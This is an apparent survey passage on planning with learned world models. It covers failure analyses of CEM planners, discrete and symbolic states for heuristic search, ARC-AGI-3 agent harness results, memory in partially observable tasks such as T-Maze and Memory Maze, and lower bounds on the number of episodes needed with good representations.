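In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the predicted cost of known solutions with that of the plans CEM tried on several tasks. On Push-T with goals 30 steps away, the known solution had a lower predicted cost than anything CEM tried in 29 of DINO-WM's 34 failures, so the search was too weak in those cases. Yin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on Push-T, Wall and PointMaze. The models they tested mostly took actions as input in blocks of five. The usual CEM samples the five actions independently, so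 the actions' effects largely cancel. Sampling one action per block cut failures from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes, with the same models, costs and number of rollouts.

The results were different on Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks. The cost gave a successful plan a better score than a failed one 94% of the time when it was computed from real outcomes. That fell to 54%, where 50% is chance, when it was computed from the model's predictions, so the problem was in the predictions rather than the cost. The planner solved at most 87 of 168 tasks when it used the model to choose among recorded action sequences, while averaging the 30 most relevant sequences without the model solved 127. Since the model was unreliable even on recorded behaviour, ordinary prediction error was probably a large part of the problem.

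On Cube, the planning cost ranks plans poorly. Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, scored 300 plans per starting state with LeWorldModel and compared the ranking with the true physical distance to the goal. Using real outcomes instead of predictions raised the rank correlation from 0.193 to 0.631 on Push-T and from 0.464 to 0.975 on Reacher. On Cube, the correlation stayed near zero for all five kinds of model they tested. The cost also causes failures on TwoRoom, even for some nearby goals. In *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold*, the planner failed on 16 problems with goals 25 steps away when it had exact predictions, but solved 11 of them with the learned predictor.

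The cause of failure can also change with distance to the goal. When Jia and colleagues moved the Push-T goals twice as far away, half of DINO-WM's failures no longer came from too little search. In those cases, the search had found plans with predicted costs at least as low as the known solution's. In their tests, quadrupling the search improved real outcomes only where too little search had been the problem, so it is a less promising remedy for distant goals.

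## States as graph nodes, symbols and text

Sampling and gradient planners compare plans by predicted cost and never check whether two plans lead to the same state. Classical search algorithms avoid most of their work by making that check, but it requires states that can be recognised when they are reached again, which continuous latent vectors don't provide. Researchers have therefore given planners discrete states to search over, such as stored images, learned codes, or descriptions written in text and code.

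### What A* needs from a state

Dijkstra's algorithm keeps a table of the states it has reached and the smallest number of steps it has found to each. It repeatedly extends the state with the smallest number. A* also uses a heuristic $h(s)$, which estimates the number of steps from state $s$ to the goal, and extends the state with the lowest value of

$$f(s) = g(s) + h(s)$$

where $g(s)$ is the number of steps taken so far. If $h$ never overestimates, the path that A* returns is a shortest one.

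Whenever either algorithm reaches a state, it checks whether that state is already in the table and whether it is the goal. In the two-room floor plan, the table limits the work to four moves from each cell, or 804 moves in total. Without the table, the algorithms would treat every route to a cell as a new state.

Neither check works on ordinary latent vectors. Two routes to the same cell produce slightly different prediction errors, so the two vectors almost never match exactly. If the planner accepts any vector within some tolerance, it misses every match when the tolerance is too small and merges the two sides of a wall when it is too large. Rounding doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose each of 192 components follows a standard Gaussian, and the vectors from the two routes differ by 0.01 in every component. If the planner rounds to whole numbers, each component has only about a 1%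 chance of rounding differently, but the chance that at least one of the 192 does is about 85%.

### Stored observations as nodes

An agent can keep its continuous latent space and search over images it has already recorded. Nikolay Savinov, Alexey Dosovitskiy and Vladlen Koltun did this in 2018 for navigation in unfamiliar mazes. Their agent built a graph from five minutes of footage, linking consecutive frames as well as frames that a trained network classified as close together. It reached about three times as many goals as the best competing method.

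*Search on the Replay Buffer* (Benjamin Eysenbach, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Sergey Levine, 2019) builds a graph whose nodes are observations from the replay buffer, the store of past experience that a reinforcement learning agent trains on. A value function estimates the number of steps between any two observations, and the agent adds an edge only if the estimate is below a limit. The agent then finds a shortest path through the graph and uses an ordinary learned policy to reach each waypoint. The value function therefore only has to be accurate over short distances, where its estimates are most reliable. The method solved image-based navigation tasks of more than 100 steps.

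The size of a graph that connects every pair of observations grows with the square of their number, so later methods kept fewer nodes. Zhiao Huang, Fangchen Liu and Hao Su (2019) chose landmarks one at a time, each being the stored state farthest from those already chosen. Lunjun Zhang, Ge Yang and Bradly Stadie (2021) learned landmarks as cluster centres in a latent space where distance reflects the number of steps between states. ALPS later used its Laplacian clusters in a similar way.

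One false edge in a state graph can make planning fail. Suppose the graph of the two-room floor plan has a node for every cell and correct edges between neighbouring cells. The start and the goal lie on either side of the dividing wall, and their images are almost identical, so the value function estimates that they are 2 steps apart when the true distance is 20, and the graph gets an edge between them. With this edge, the shortest route goes through the wall for 45% of all pairs with one cell in each room. An agent that follows such a route walks into the wall, plans again from the same cell and gets the same route. Adding more correct edges doesn't help, because the route through the false edge is still the shortest.

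False edges are also hard to avoid. A thousand stored observations form 999,000 ordered pairs, so a network that wrongly links one pair in 10,000 creates about 100 false edges. As with learned dynamics models, the search tends to find these errors, because an underestimated distance looks like a shortcut. Eysenbach and his co-authors combined several value networks to make the estimates more robust. *Sparse Graphical Memory*, by Scott Emmons, Ajay Jain, Michael Laskin and colleagues (2020), merges two observations only if they are interchangeable both as starting points and as goals, and deletes edges that the agent fails to follow. But if a clumsy policy fails once at the only doorway between two rooms, deleting that edge disconnects the rooms in the graph.

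These graphs also contain only situations that the agent has recorded. That may be enough for a maze, but four blocks can be arranged in 20 places in about 116,000 ways if no two share a place. To plan through arrangements it has never seen, an agent needs a model of what its actions do.

### Symbols defined by skills

*From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2018) argues that an agent's skills, or options, determine the symbols it needs for planning. For each skill, the agent needs to know the precondition, which is the set of states from which the skill can run, and the effect, which is the set of states in which it can end. A sequence of skills is certain to work if, before each skill, every state the agent might be in belongs to that skill's precondition. The paper proves that these sets are necessary and sufficient for determining whether a sequence is certain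 to work.

In the corridor with the key and the door, "fetch the key" always ends with the agent in cell 1 holding the key, and "go to the door" can start from any cell if the agent has the key. The effect of the first skill satisfies the precondition of the second, so the plan works in that order. The agent can check this with the symbol "has the key" and doesn't need the cell number. If another skill worked only from cell 3, the agent would also need a symbol for "in cell 3".

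An agent can learn these sets by trying its skills and recording where they succeed and where they end. Classifiers represent the preconditions, and probability distributions represent the effects. Konidaris and colleagues used the resulting symbols to solve a simulated playroom problem in milliseconds with a standard planner. They also had a mobile robot build its own symbols for a manipulation task from point clouds, map locations and joint angles. The method handles raw sensor data, but the robot had to start with working skills, because the symbols are defined in terms of them.

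### Binary codes for heuristic search

Agostinelli and Soltani's DeepCubeAI (2024) learns discrete states from images without any skills. It solves puzzles such as the Rubik's Cube and Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can get them stuck in corners. Soltani and Agostinelli (2026), in *Stable Planning through Aligned Representations in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe its three stages:

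1. Train a world model whose latent state is a list of zeros and ones. The encoder's last layer produces numbers between 0 and 1, and the model rounds them.
2. Use the world model to generate experience, and train a heuristic on it with Q-learning. Given the codes of a state and a goal, the heuristic estimates the remaining cost after each possible action.
3. Run Q* search, a version of A* that gets the estimates for all the actions from a single evaluation of the network.

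Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so it gives gradient descent nothing to follow. Training therefore treats the rounding step as if it passed its input through unchanged, a trick known as the straight-through estimator. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\omega)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \omega\,\mathcal{L}_m$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ is the error in reconstructing the image and $\mathcal{L}_m$ is the mismatch between the predicted and actual next codes. The weight $\omega$ starts small and grows until the two terms count equally. The encoder thus learns to tell images apart before it comes under much pressure to be predictable, which guards against collapse.

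Rounding also removes small prediction errors. If every component is off by less than 0.5, rounding restores the exact code and the next prediction starts with no error. In an experiment with 100 sequences of 10,000 steps each, rounding prevented errors from accumulating, while a continuous version drifted. But if any component is off by more than 0.5, rounding leaves the model in a different state. To have a 90% chance of completing 10,000 steps without such an error, the model must produce fewer than about one wrong code per 95,000 steps.

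DeepCubeAI solved all 1,000 clean test problems in each puzzle. On the cube, it examined about 200,000 states per problem and found solutions averaging 23 moves in about six seconds. Without search, an agent that always took the action with the lowest estimated remaining cost solved none of the cubes and 42% of the Sokoban problems.

### SPAR and noisy images

Exact codes are fragile when the images change. If the lighting differs between two photographs of the same cube, the encoder may give them different codes, and then neither the goal test nor the table of visited states works. Training the world model on noisy images didn't solve the problem, because the noise changes at each step and makes a move with a fixed outcome appear random. Soltani and Agostinelli found that a model trained this way predicted the next code with only about 50% accuracy. At that rate, the chance of correctly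 predicting 23 moves in a row is about one in eight million.

Their method, SPAR, leaves the clean world model and the heuristic alone and replaces only the encoder. A new alignment network $A$ receives a noisy version $\bar s_t$ of an image and learns to output the code $\tilde s_t$ that the original encoder gives the clean version:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\lVert A(\bar s_t^{(i)}) - \tilde s_t^{(i)} \big\rVert^2$$

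At test time, SPAR rounds the output of $A$, and the search then runs exactly as it would on clean images. Handling a new kind of noise requires retraining only $A$. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Images | SPAR | DeepCubeAI | Lowest estimated cost, no search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubik's Cube, clean | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Rubik's Cube, 16 kinds of noise | 89.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Rubik's Cube, phone photographs | 50 | 0 | 0 |
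| Sokoban, clean | 100 | 100 | 41.9 |
| Sokoban, 18 kinds of noise | 96.3 | 0 | 0 |

Only ten cubes were photographed, so the true success rate on photographs could be anywhere from about 24% to 76%. Still, the network had never received a real photograph in training. On Sokoban, success was 52.2% when random objects covered parts of the image and at least 92% with every other kind of noise. Soltani and Agostinelli point out that in many failures the noise hid information that the code needs.

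Two of the reported failures had 98.75% and 99.5% of their bits right. A continuous planner might have worked despite errors that small, but in a search over exact codes, a few wrong bits describe a different puzzle.

SPAR also depends on conditions that rarely hold in robotics. Its training needs clean and noisy versions of the same state, which are easy to generate when a program draws the puzzle. The puzzles also have discrete states and moves with fixed outcomes. In Push-T, the block can lie at any angle, so two slightly different angles must sometimes share a code. If the same push from those two angles then leads to different codes, the model has to represent a predictable outcome as random.

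### ARC-AGI-3

Large pretrained models can describe a state in words or code without training on the task. The clearest test of this is ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. In each game, the agent receives a 64 × 64 grid in 16 colours and a list of permitted actions, but no rules or stated goal. The score compares the number of actions the agent needs with the number people needed on their first attempt.

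Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best model scored 0.51% when ARC-AGI-3 launched and 7.78% in July. By the autumn, the leading models had nearly solved the benchmark, but their scores depended heavily on how the test setup handled the agent's record of the game. In the standard setup, the model has to decide which notes to carry from one move to the next. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

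ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the first row of the table below. The standard scores in the other rows come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and the adapted score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
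| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

The gaps of 16 to 48 points come from the same models playing the same games, so keeping track of the state accounts for much of the difficulty. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the same finding for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no frontier model had got past the first level in the standard setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and condense its context.

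ARC Prize published some of the notes that GPT-6 Astra wrote for itself. One, from frame 708 of a game, reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", where P is the player's position and "empty" means it is carrying nothing. Others list the lengths of moving parts, the screen position of each control, and plans such as extending one part to length 3 before retracting another to length 2. The notes reduce 4,096 coloured cells to a few variables, and each step of a plan stands for several actions. In the adapted setup, Astra finished 96% of levels in fewer actions than the median person.

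Some agents write the state and the rules as a program. In a setup where Astra could run code, it wrote a route finder for a maze game, then separate programs for combat and moving patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. In Schema, a system by Zeng and colleagues, the model decides what the objects and variables are, writes the rules as a program, tests it against the recorded moves, and uses it to plan. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13% in the normal setup and 95% with Schema, although when games scored below 80, Schema reran them at a higher reasoning effort and kept the better result.

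*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56% with an open model on a single graphics card and no internet access. The agent keeps confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files, so they aren't lost when its context fills up.

A program makes a good latent state for search because its variables have exact values, so the planner can recognise a situation it has met before. A correct program also predicts 500 steps ahead as reliably as one step ahead. A wrong rule misleads the planner as badly as a false edge in a graph, so these agents keep checking their programs against the game.

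### Ready-made abstractions

These agents must discover each game's rules and work out which coloured cells form one object. But they have several advantages over an agent with a camera. The grid has no sensor noise, and ARC Prize notes that the games have deterministic mechanics and closed-ended goals. The games also use only basic notions, such as objects and simple geometry, for which a pretrained model already has words and programming tools.

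In TwoRoom, this would mean giving the planner the dot's coordinates and a map of the walls. Finding the shortest route would then take a few lines of code. Singh's planner used part of this approach when it measured distance between decoded positions. Grasping a cube is harder to handle this way, because a vision system has to decide from nearly identical images whether a symbol such as "the gripper is holding the cube" is true.

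ARC-AGI-3 is therefore strong evidence that agents can plan over hundreds of steps when they already have an abstraction that fits the problem. It is much weaker evidence about whether they can learn a new abstraction from camera images, as LeWorldModel and related models try to do.

### The same state in a different display

Even when the state is given as text, an agent may learn to use it only in the form it saw in training. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained language models to carry out chains of 4, 8 or 16 operations on tables. At each step, the prompt described the tables made so far and offered two operations, one correct. The full display printed every table, while the compact display printed only the tables the correct operation needed and listed the others by name.

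A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on four-step chains with the full display solved 20 of 20 four-step tasks, 5 of 20 eight-step tasks and none of the 16-step tasks. With the compact display, the same model solved 18 of 20 at 16 steps. Because the compact display partly reveals the answer, Nie and colleagues also tested the full display with an added line naming the tables needed next. With this hint, the model solved 7 of 20 tasks at 16 steps using the full display and 19 of 20 using the compact one, so the hint explains only part of the difference.

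They then trained on 16-step chains in one display and tested in both. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 50. The smaller model's figures cover three training runs.

| Model and training display | Tested with full display | Tested with compact display |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, full | 35–49 | 24–50 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, compact | 0, 0, 0 | 50, 50, 50 |
| 8 billion parameters, full | 50 | 50 |
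| 8 billion parameters, compact | 0 | 49 |

Models trained on the compact display failed completely once the irrelevant tables reappeared, although the tasks were the same. Models trained on a display that always showed the two newest tables, whichever operation was correct, failed almost as badly, solving 38 to 44 tasks with that display but only 2 with the full one. Training had taught the models which operation to choose when the irrelevant tables were hidden, but not how to ignore those tables.

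The pattern doesn't fully hold on ScienceWorld, a text-based simulator of school science experiments. Compact training of a 27-billion-parameter model improved its choice of single actions in both displays, to 79% and 77%, but transfer to longer tasks was still poor. After training only on short tasks, the model completed short tasks in 26 of 30 attempts and long ones in 5 of 30, though the long tasks also involved different experiments. Adding longer tasks to training raised single-action accuracy from 70% to 82%, but completions fell from 46 to 27 out of 90. Nie and colleagues measured single-action accuracy from states on a correct path, whereas an agent working alone also has to act from states created by its own mistakes.

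## Remembering what is out of sight

In Nie and colleagues' table tasks, the prompt included the tables the agent needed at every step, so the agent never had to remember them. A robot with a camera often has to remember what it has seen. If it puts a cup in a drawer and closes it, later images don't show the cup, so the robot can know where the cup is only from earlier images. In a partially observable environment like this one, the agent's state has to summarise the history, meaning everything the agent has observed and done so far.

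### Belief states

The ideal summary is the belief state, which gives the probability of every possible hidden state given the history. When the agent takes action $a$ and receives observation $o'$, Bayes' rule turns the old belief $b$ into the new one:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o' \mid s') \sum_s P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\sum_{s''} O(o' \mid s'') \sum_s P(s'' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}$$

The sum over $s$ moves the old belief forward through the transition function. Multiplying by $O(o' \mid s')$, the probability of observing $o'$ in state $s'$, gives more weight to states where the new observation is likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

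Suppose a treasure is equally likely to be up or down at the end of a corridor, and a sign at the entrance is right nine times out of ten. After the agent reads "up", its belief in "up" is 0.9. The belief stays at 0.9 as the agent walks down the corridor, which looks the same in both cases. If a second, independent and equally reliable sign also reads "up", the belief rises to $0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01)$, or about 0.988.

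An agent can act optimally from the belief alone, because the value of every action depends on the history only through the belief. But Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) point out in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* that computing the belief requires a known model of the environment and is usually intractable for large or continuous state spaces. Most agents instead learn a history encoder, a network that compresses the history into a vector.

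A history encoder can leave out parts of the belief that don't affect predictions. If the maze contains a hidden colour that no camera shows and that affects nothing, the belief covers the colour but the encoder doesn't need to. In *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments*, Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2019) remove such distinctions by merging two histories whenever every possible future has the same probability after both. The resulting classes, called causal states, are the coarsest bisimulation over histories.

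*Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) gives conditions under which a learned summary is as good as the belief. For every history and action, the summary must predict the expected reward and the probabilities of the next observation. The agent must also be able to compute each summary from the previous one, the last action and the new observation. It can then predict the whole future one step at a time, updating the summary with each predicted observation. A summary that predicts only the reward and the next summary, as in TD-MPC2, meets a weaker standard. It still contains enough to determine the value of every action, but may not contain enough to predict the observations.

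### A cue 100 steps back

Lambrechts and colleagues tested recurrent networks on the T-Maze, in which a corridor leads to a crossroads and the treasure lies either up or down from there. The agent's first observation shows which way the treasure lies. Nothing in the corridor repeats this cue, so the agent has to remember it until the turn.

With a 100-step corridor, an agent that walks straight to the crossroads and turns makes 101 moves. The cue affects only what the agent observes after the last move, the turn. A model that has forgotten the cue must give both outcomes of the turn equal probability, which adds one bit to its loss, or about 0.01 bits per step averaged over the episode. If the corridor's lighting flickers, the model can lower its loss just as much by predicting each image 0.01 bits better. A model with limited capacity may therefore learn to predict the flicker and forget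 the cue.

Other common training targets do not help in the corridor either. The best action there is to keep going, and its value is the same for both cues. Latent prediction can remove even the small penalty at the crossroads, because a state that records only the agent's position is enough to predict the next such state perfectly. If the model also has to predict the reward, its state at the crossroads must contain the cue. The state one step earlier then needs the cue to predict the state at the crossroads, and so on back through 100 steps.

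Agents usually train on short windows of an episode, which makes the problem worse. If the window is shorter than the corridor, no window contains both the cue and the turn. Truncated backpropagation through time carries the network's memory over from the previous window, so the cue may still be available. But the training signal from the turn stops at the start of the window, so it cannot train the network to store the cue.

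Lambrechts and colleagues avoided this by training recurrent networks on whole histories to estimate action values, with an exploration rule that favoured walking toward the crossroads. Several designs solved the maze with a 100-step corridor, but the LSTM, a widely used recurrent network, struggled with 50 steps. The GRU, a simpler relative, struggled with 100.

Lambrechts and colleagues also estimated how much information the networks' memory contained about the belief. For the 50-step corridor, the best networks reached about 6.5 of a possible 6.67 bits, and no network with less than 5 bits got the maximum return. This measure is a weak test of whether a network remembers the cue, because the cue accounts for only one bit and the agent's position for the other 5.67. When they added irrelevant variables that drifted at random, the memory's information about those variables fell during training,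 while its information about the relevant variables rose.

Ni and colleagues compared training signals on 20 MiniGrid tasks, in which an agent in a small grid world sees only nearby cells and receives a reward only on success. Recurrent agents that also learned to predict the next observation did best on average, followed by agents that predicted their next latent state, then agents that learned only values. Predicting observations can help memory when observations are clean and later ones often depend on earlier ones. On simulated robot tasks with many random numbers added to the observations, predicting observations lost its advantage and predicting latent states was more robust.

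### Where an agent can keep the past

A recurrent network keeps a vector of fixed size and updates it at every step, $h_t = u(h_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$. In an LSTM, a forget gate multiplies each stored number by a factor between 0 and 1 before anything new is added. To keep half of a stored value for 100 steps, the gate has to stay at about 0.993. At 0.95, only 0.6% would be left.

A state-space model also keeps a fixed-size vector, but its update is linear in that vector:

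$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t z_t$$

The linear form lets a computer process all the steps of a training sequence in parallel, so training on long windows takes less time. In Mamba, a recent design, $A_t$ and $B_t$ depend on the input, so what the model keeps can vary with the input.

A transformer keeps the last $W$ latent states uncompressed and can attend to any of them directly. It doesn't have to copy the cue forward from state to state, which is why Ni and colleagues say that transformers do not satisfy their recurrence condition. But it loses the cue after $W$ steps, and the computation needed for ordinary attention grows with the square of the window length.

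An external memory stores past observations in a bank or a map outside the network. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) classifies memories by where they store information, how they update it, and whether the planner queries them explicitly. A memory's usefulness depends heavily on the query. WorldMem, a world model for Minecraft, retrieves stored frames whose camera position and direction resemble the current ones. This helps an agent that returns to a room, but at the crossroads of the T-Maze, WorldMem would probably retrieve nearby corridor frames rather than the sign 100 steps away.

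In *On Memory*, Laird and Clark (2025) attached four kinds of memory to the same transformer, which had a ten-step window: a store of recent latent states, a Mamba model, a small network whose weights change at every step, and a matrix LSTM, which stores associations in a matrix. The memory first processed a stretch of a recorded walk through a maze, and the model then had to reproduce that stretch without the images. Over 10 steps, the matrix LSTM had the highest image similarity, 0.78 out of 1, compared with 0.74 for stored latent states and 0.70 with no added memory. Over 50 steps, the same configuration had the largest latent error of all the memory types.

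Laird and Clark suggest that the matrix LSTM did well because its forget gate fades older information, which suits next-frame prediction. The T-Maze requires the opposite, since the cue is the oldest information in the episode. Laird and Clark did not test whether better recall leads to better decisions.

### Memory Maze

Memory Maze, introduced by Jurgis Pašukonis, Timothy Lillicrap and Danijar Hafner, measures an agent's memory by its score on a navigation task. The agent moves through a randomly generated 3D maze with a first-person view, and the border of the image shows the colour of the object it must find next. Touching that object earns 1 point and sets a new target, so an agent that remembers the layout and the objects' positions scores higher. The three smaller mazes have three objects and the largest has six.

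The main advance was Recall to Imagine (R2I; Samsami and colleagues, 2024), which replaces the recurrent network in a Dreamer agent with a state-space model. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte, 2026) compares R2I with DreamerV3 and with TWISTER, an earlier transformer-based agent by two of the same researchers. The paper also tests storing the memory in the model's weights. The agent copies its trained networks at the start of each test episode, then keeps training the copy at every step on a mixture of old data and data from the current episode.

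The table gives average scores without and with these weight updates. All agents trained for 100 million steps except in the last row.

| Player | 9×9 | 11×11 | 13×13 | 15×15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 26.4 | 44.3 | 55.5 | 67.7 |
| Shortest path to every target | 34.8 | 58.0 | 74.5 | 87.7 |
| DreamerV3, recurrent | 32.7 / 32.5 | 33.0 / 37.8 | 22.1 / 32.5 | 6.0 / 7.9 |
| TWISTER, transformer | 28.2 / 30.6 | 33.5 / 42.1 | 29.7 / 42.3 | 23.1 / 31.5 |
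| R2I, state-space | 32.5 / 32.3 | 45.9 / 47.8 | 45.9 / 53.0 | 20.3 / 29.3 |
| R2I, 400 million steps | 33.7 / 33.8 | 52.3 / 52.4 | 60.1 / 63.0 | 42.0 / 54.1 |

With enough training, R2I beats the human average on the three smaller mazes. On the largest, it reaches 62% of the human score without weight updates and 80% with them. The updates help more as the episode goes on, and by step 4,000 the agent collects rewards 54% faster with them.

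A control experiment shows that the gain comes from memory, not extra training. On a simplified two-dimensional version of the largest maze, DreamerV3 scored 46.2 without updates, 185.0 with them, and 47.0 when the updates used only old training data. The method is slow, taking about 40 minutes per episode in the largest 3D maze.

The method probably suits Memory Maze because the agent passes the same walls many times, so learning the layout repeatedly lowers the prediction loss within the episode. In the T-Maze the cue matters once, at the end, so training on the episode so far would do little to make the model store it.

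### Replacing an old memory

An agent also needs to update its memory when information goes out of date. Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, chained T-Mazes so that each corridor starts with a new cue that replaces the last. An episode succeeds only if the agent makes every turn correctly. The table gives success rates in percent for corridors of up to ten steps.

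| Corridors | LSTM | Transformer (GTrXL) | Fast and Forgetful Memory | Stable Hadamard Memory | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, always 10 steps | 100 | 43 | 100 | 84 | 50 |
| 10, always 10 steps | 83 | 2 | 73 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, random length | 100 | 57 | 100 | 91 | 24 |
| 10, random length | 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fast and Forgetful Memory fades old information according to fixed rules, and it handled ten corridors only when their length never varied. The LSTM's forget gate learns when to discard information, and Shchendrigin and colleagues believe this explains the LSTM's success. They attribute the transformer's failure on a single corridor to unstable training when rewards are rare. The transformer's context window was longer than the episode, so it had enough context, and it did solve a simple grid task with frequent rewards.

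The LSTM was the best network in this experiment but among the worst in Lambrechts and colleagues' 50-step corridor. The two groups used different learning algorithms. Their corridors also differ greatly in length, so the new result is weak evidence about remembering a cue for 100 steps.

In Shchendrigin and colleagues' harder test, Color-Cubes, the agent must visit three coloured cubes on a 5×5 grid in a given order, while the cubes sometimes jump to new places and their colours are mostly hidden. The agent has to update what it knows about one cube while keeping what it knows about the others. Every agent scored zero on both versions with more than one cube.

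### Hidden objects in latent predictors

A model's predictions can lack information that its encoder captures. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) hid a moving ball from V-JEPA 2 and compared the predictor's output for the hidden region with the encodings of two scenes, one with the ball still there and one with it gone. For one model size, the prediction was closer to the scene with the ball in 92% of cases at first, and in none 0.27 seconds later. The ball also disappeared quickly from the predictions of the two other sizes.

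When a box closed over the ball, a probe could recover the box's contents from the output of V-JEPA 2's encoder for 3.5 seconds. When applied to the predictor's output, the encoder's probe found the ball in only 2% of scenes after half a second. Xie and Alanwar suggest that V-JEPA 2's training lets it fill in a hidden region from what is visible around it at the same instant, so it has little need for earlier frames.

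Further training fixed this fault in the box tests. The predictor kept the ball in all of them, up from 5%, after 3,000 more steps on artificial scenes with boxes, with the encoder frozen. Xie and Alanwar did not test V-JEPA 2-AC's separate predictor.

*UWM-JEPA* (Radha and Goktas, 2026) builds uncertainty into the latent state. The state is a density matrix, an object from quantum mechanics that can represent a mixture of possibilities. The predictor can only rotate this matrix, so a rollout cannot erase the uncertainty it represents. On a small task, the model predicted the direction of a hidden velocity five steps ahead with 77% accuracy. A comparable LSTM-based model always gave the more common answer and scored 53%.

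The density-matrix model still scored 73% when it received no actions, so most of that advantage does not come from planning with them. The difference lies in the predictor, because both models encoded the past equally well. Beyond about ten steps, little useful information could be recovered from either model's rollouts.

### Planners that receive a few frames

Most of the JEPA planners in the earlier sections have very little memory. LeWorldModel receives at most three frames, and the best context lengths in Terver and colleagues' comparison were three to five frames. Three frames spaced five steps apart span ten steps, so the T-Maze cue would drop out of the context about a tenth of the way down the corridor.

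This did not hurt their results because the camera usually shows the whole scene. In TwoRoom, Push-T, Reacher and Cube, a goal 100 steps away tests the planner's predictions, cost function and search, but the agent has nothing to remember except perhaps recent motion. Success with distant goals on these tasks is therefore not evidence that a planner can use information from 100 steps ago.

*EpicWorldModel* (Feng, Ost et al., 2026) tested JEPA planners when the goal starts out of view. It replaced the single prediction of a LeWorldModel-style planner with several sampled futures and gave plans a bonus when those futures disagreed, which encourages the agent to look where it is uncertain. In a simulated kitchen, a robot had to drive to the fridge. When less than half of the fridge was visible at the start, the original planner succeeded in 0 of 6 attempts, sampling alone in 1, and sampling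 with the bonus in 5.

With the fridge almost fully visible, the original planner succeeded in 10 of 22 attempts, compared with 21 for the sampling version and 19 with the bonus. Much of the overall gain therefore comes from a better predictor, and the evidence for exploration comes from six episodes. Sampling raised success from 64.5% to 86% on a giant maze with a limited view, but made little difference with the four-legged robot. Feng and colleagues tested whether an agent can find something it has not yet seen, which is a different skill from returning to a fridge it has already passed.

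## How much experience a good representation saves

A good state representation should shorten a robot's search for a fridge it has never seen. But even a representation that can express the best plan can leave an agent needing an impossible amount of experience to find that plan. To work out when this happens, theorists assume the agent has its representation from the start and calculate how many episodes it needs.

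### A tree with one reward

*Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) builds its examples on a tree of choices. The agent starts at the root and goes left or right at each level. A tree with $H$ levels has $2^{H-1}$ endings, or about $6 \times 10^{29}$ for $H = 100$. One ending gives a reward of 1 and the others give nothing. The agent knows where every sequence of moves leads, but not which ending has the reward.

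A representation that describes each move by one number, +1 for left and −1 for right, can express the best plan. Only one state in each level lies on the path to the reward. In all the others both moves have value zero, so a rule such as "go left at level 7" is optimal for every state in that level. A list of 99 such rules is a perfect policy. But the agent can find this policy only by trying endings, and each failure rules out only one ending. To succeed with probability 0.9 wherever the reward is, the agent has to try about 90% of the endings.

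### Values that fit approximately

Features that describe values might be expected to help more. The main theorem of Du and colleagues has these premises:

1. The agent receives $d$ numbers, called features, for every state and action.
2. For every policy, some linear function of the features matches the policy's action values everywhere to within an error $\delta$. Total reward lies between 0 and 1.
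3. The agent may know all the transitions.
4. With probability 0.9, it must return a policy whose expected reward is within 1/2 of the best.

They prove that in some problems with only two actions, any method needs a number of episodes of the order of

$$\min\big(2^H,\; e^{d\delta^2/16}\big)$$

The second term becomes comparable to the first when $\delta$ is of order $\sqrt{H/d}$. For $H = 100$ and $d = 10{,}000$ that gives 0.1, but the exact threshold depends on the constants.

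| Error $\delta$ | Episodes needed, order of magnitude |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 500 |
| 0.2 | $7 \times 10^{10}$ |
| 0.33 | $4 \times 10^{29}$ |

The theorem therefore requires the full exponential number of episodes only when the error is about a third of the range of values. At an error of 0.1, it requires no more than a few hundred.

The construction gives each state in the tree a random unit vector. Only $d$ vectors can be exactly perpendicular in $d$ dimensions, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with $d$. Suppose that any two of the vectors have a dot product of at most $\delta$ in absolute value. At each level, a linear function whose weights are the vector of the state on the rewarded path returns 1 for that state and at most $\delta$ in absolute value for the others, whose true value is 0. So every possible ending has a linear function that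 fits to within $\delta$. When the agent tries one ending and gets no reward, the functions for all the other endings still fit, so the features have not helped.

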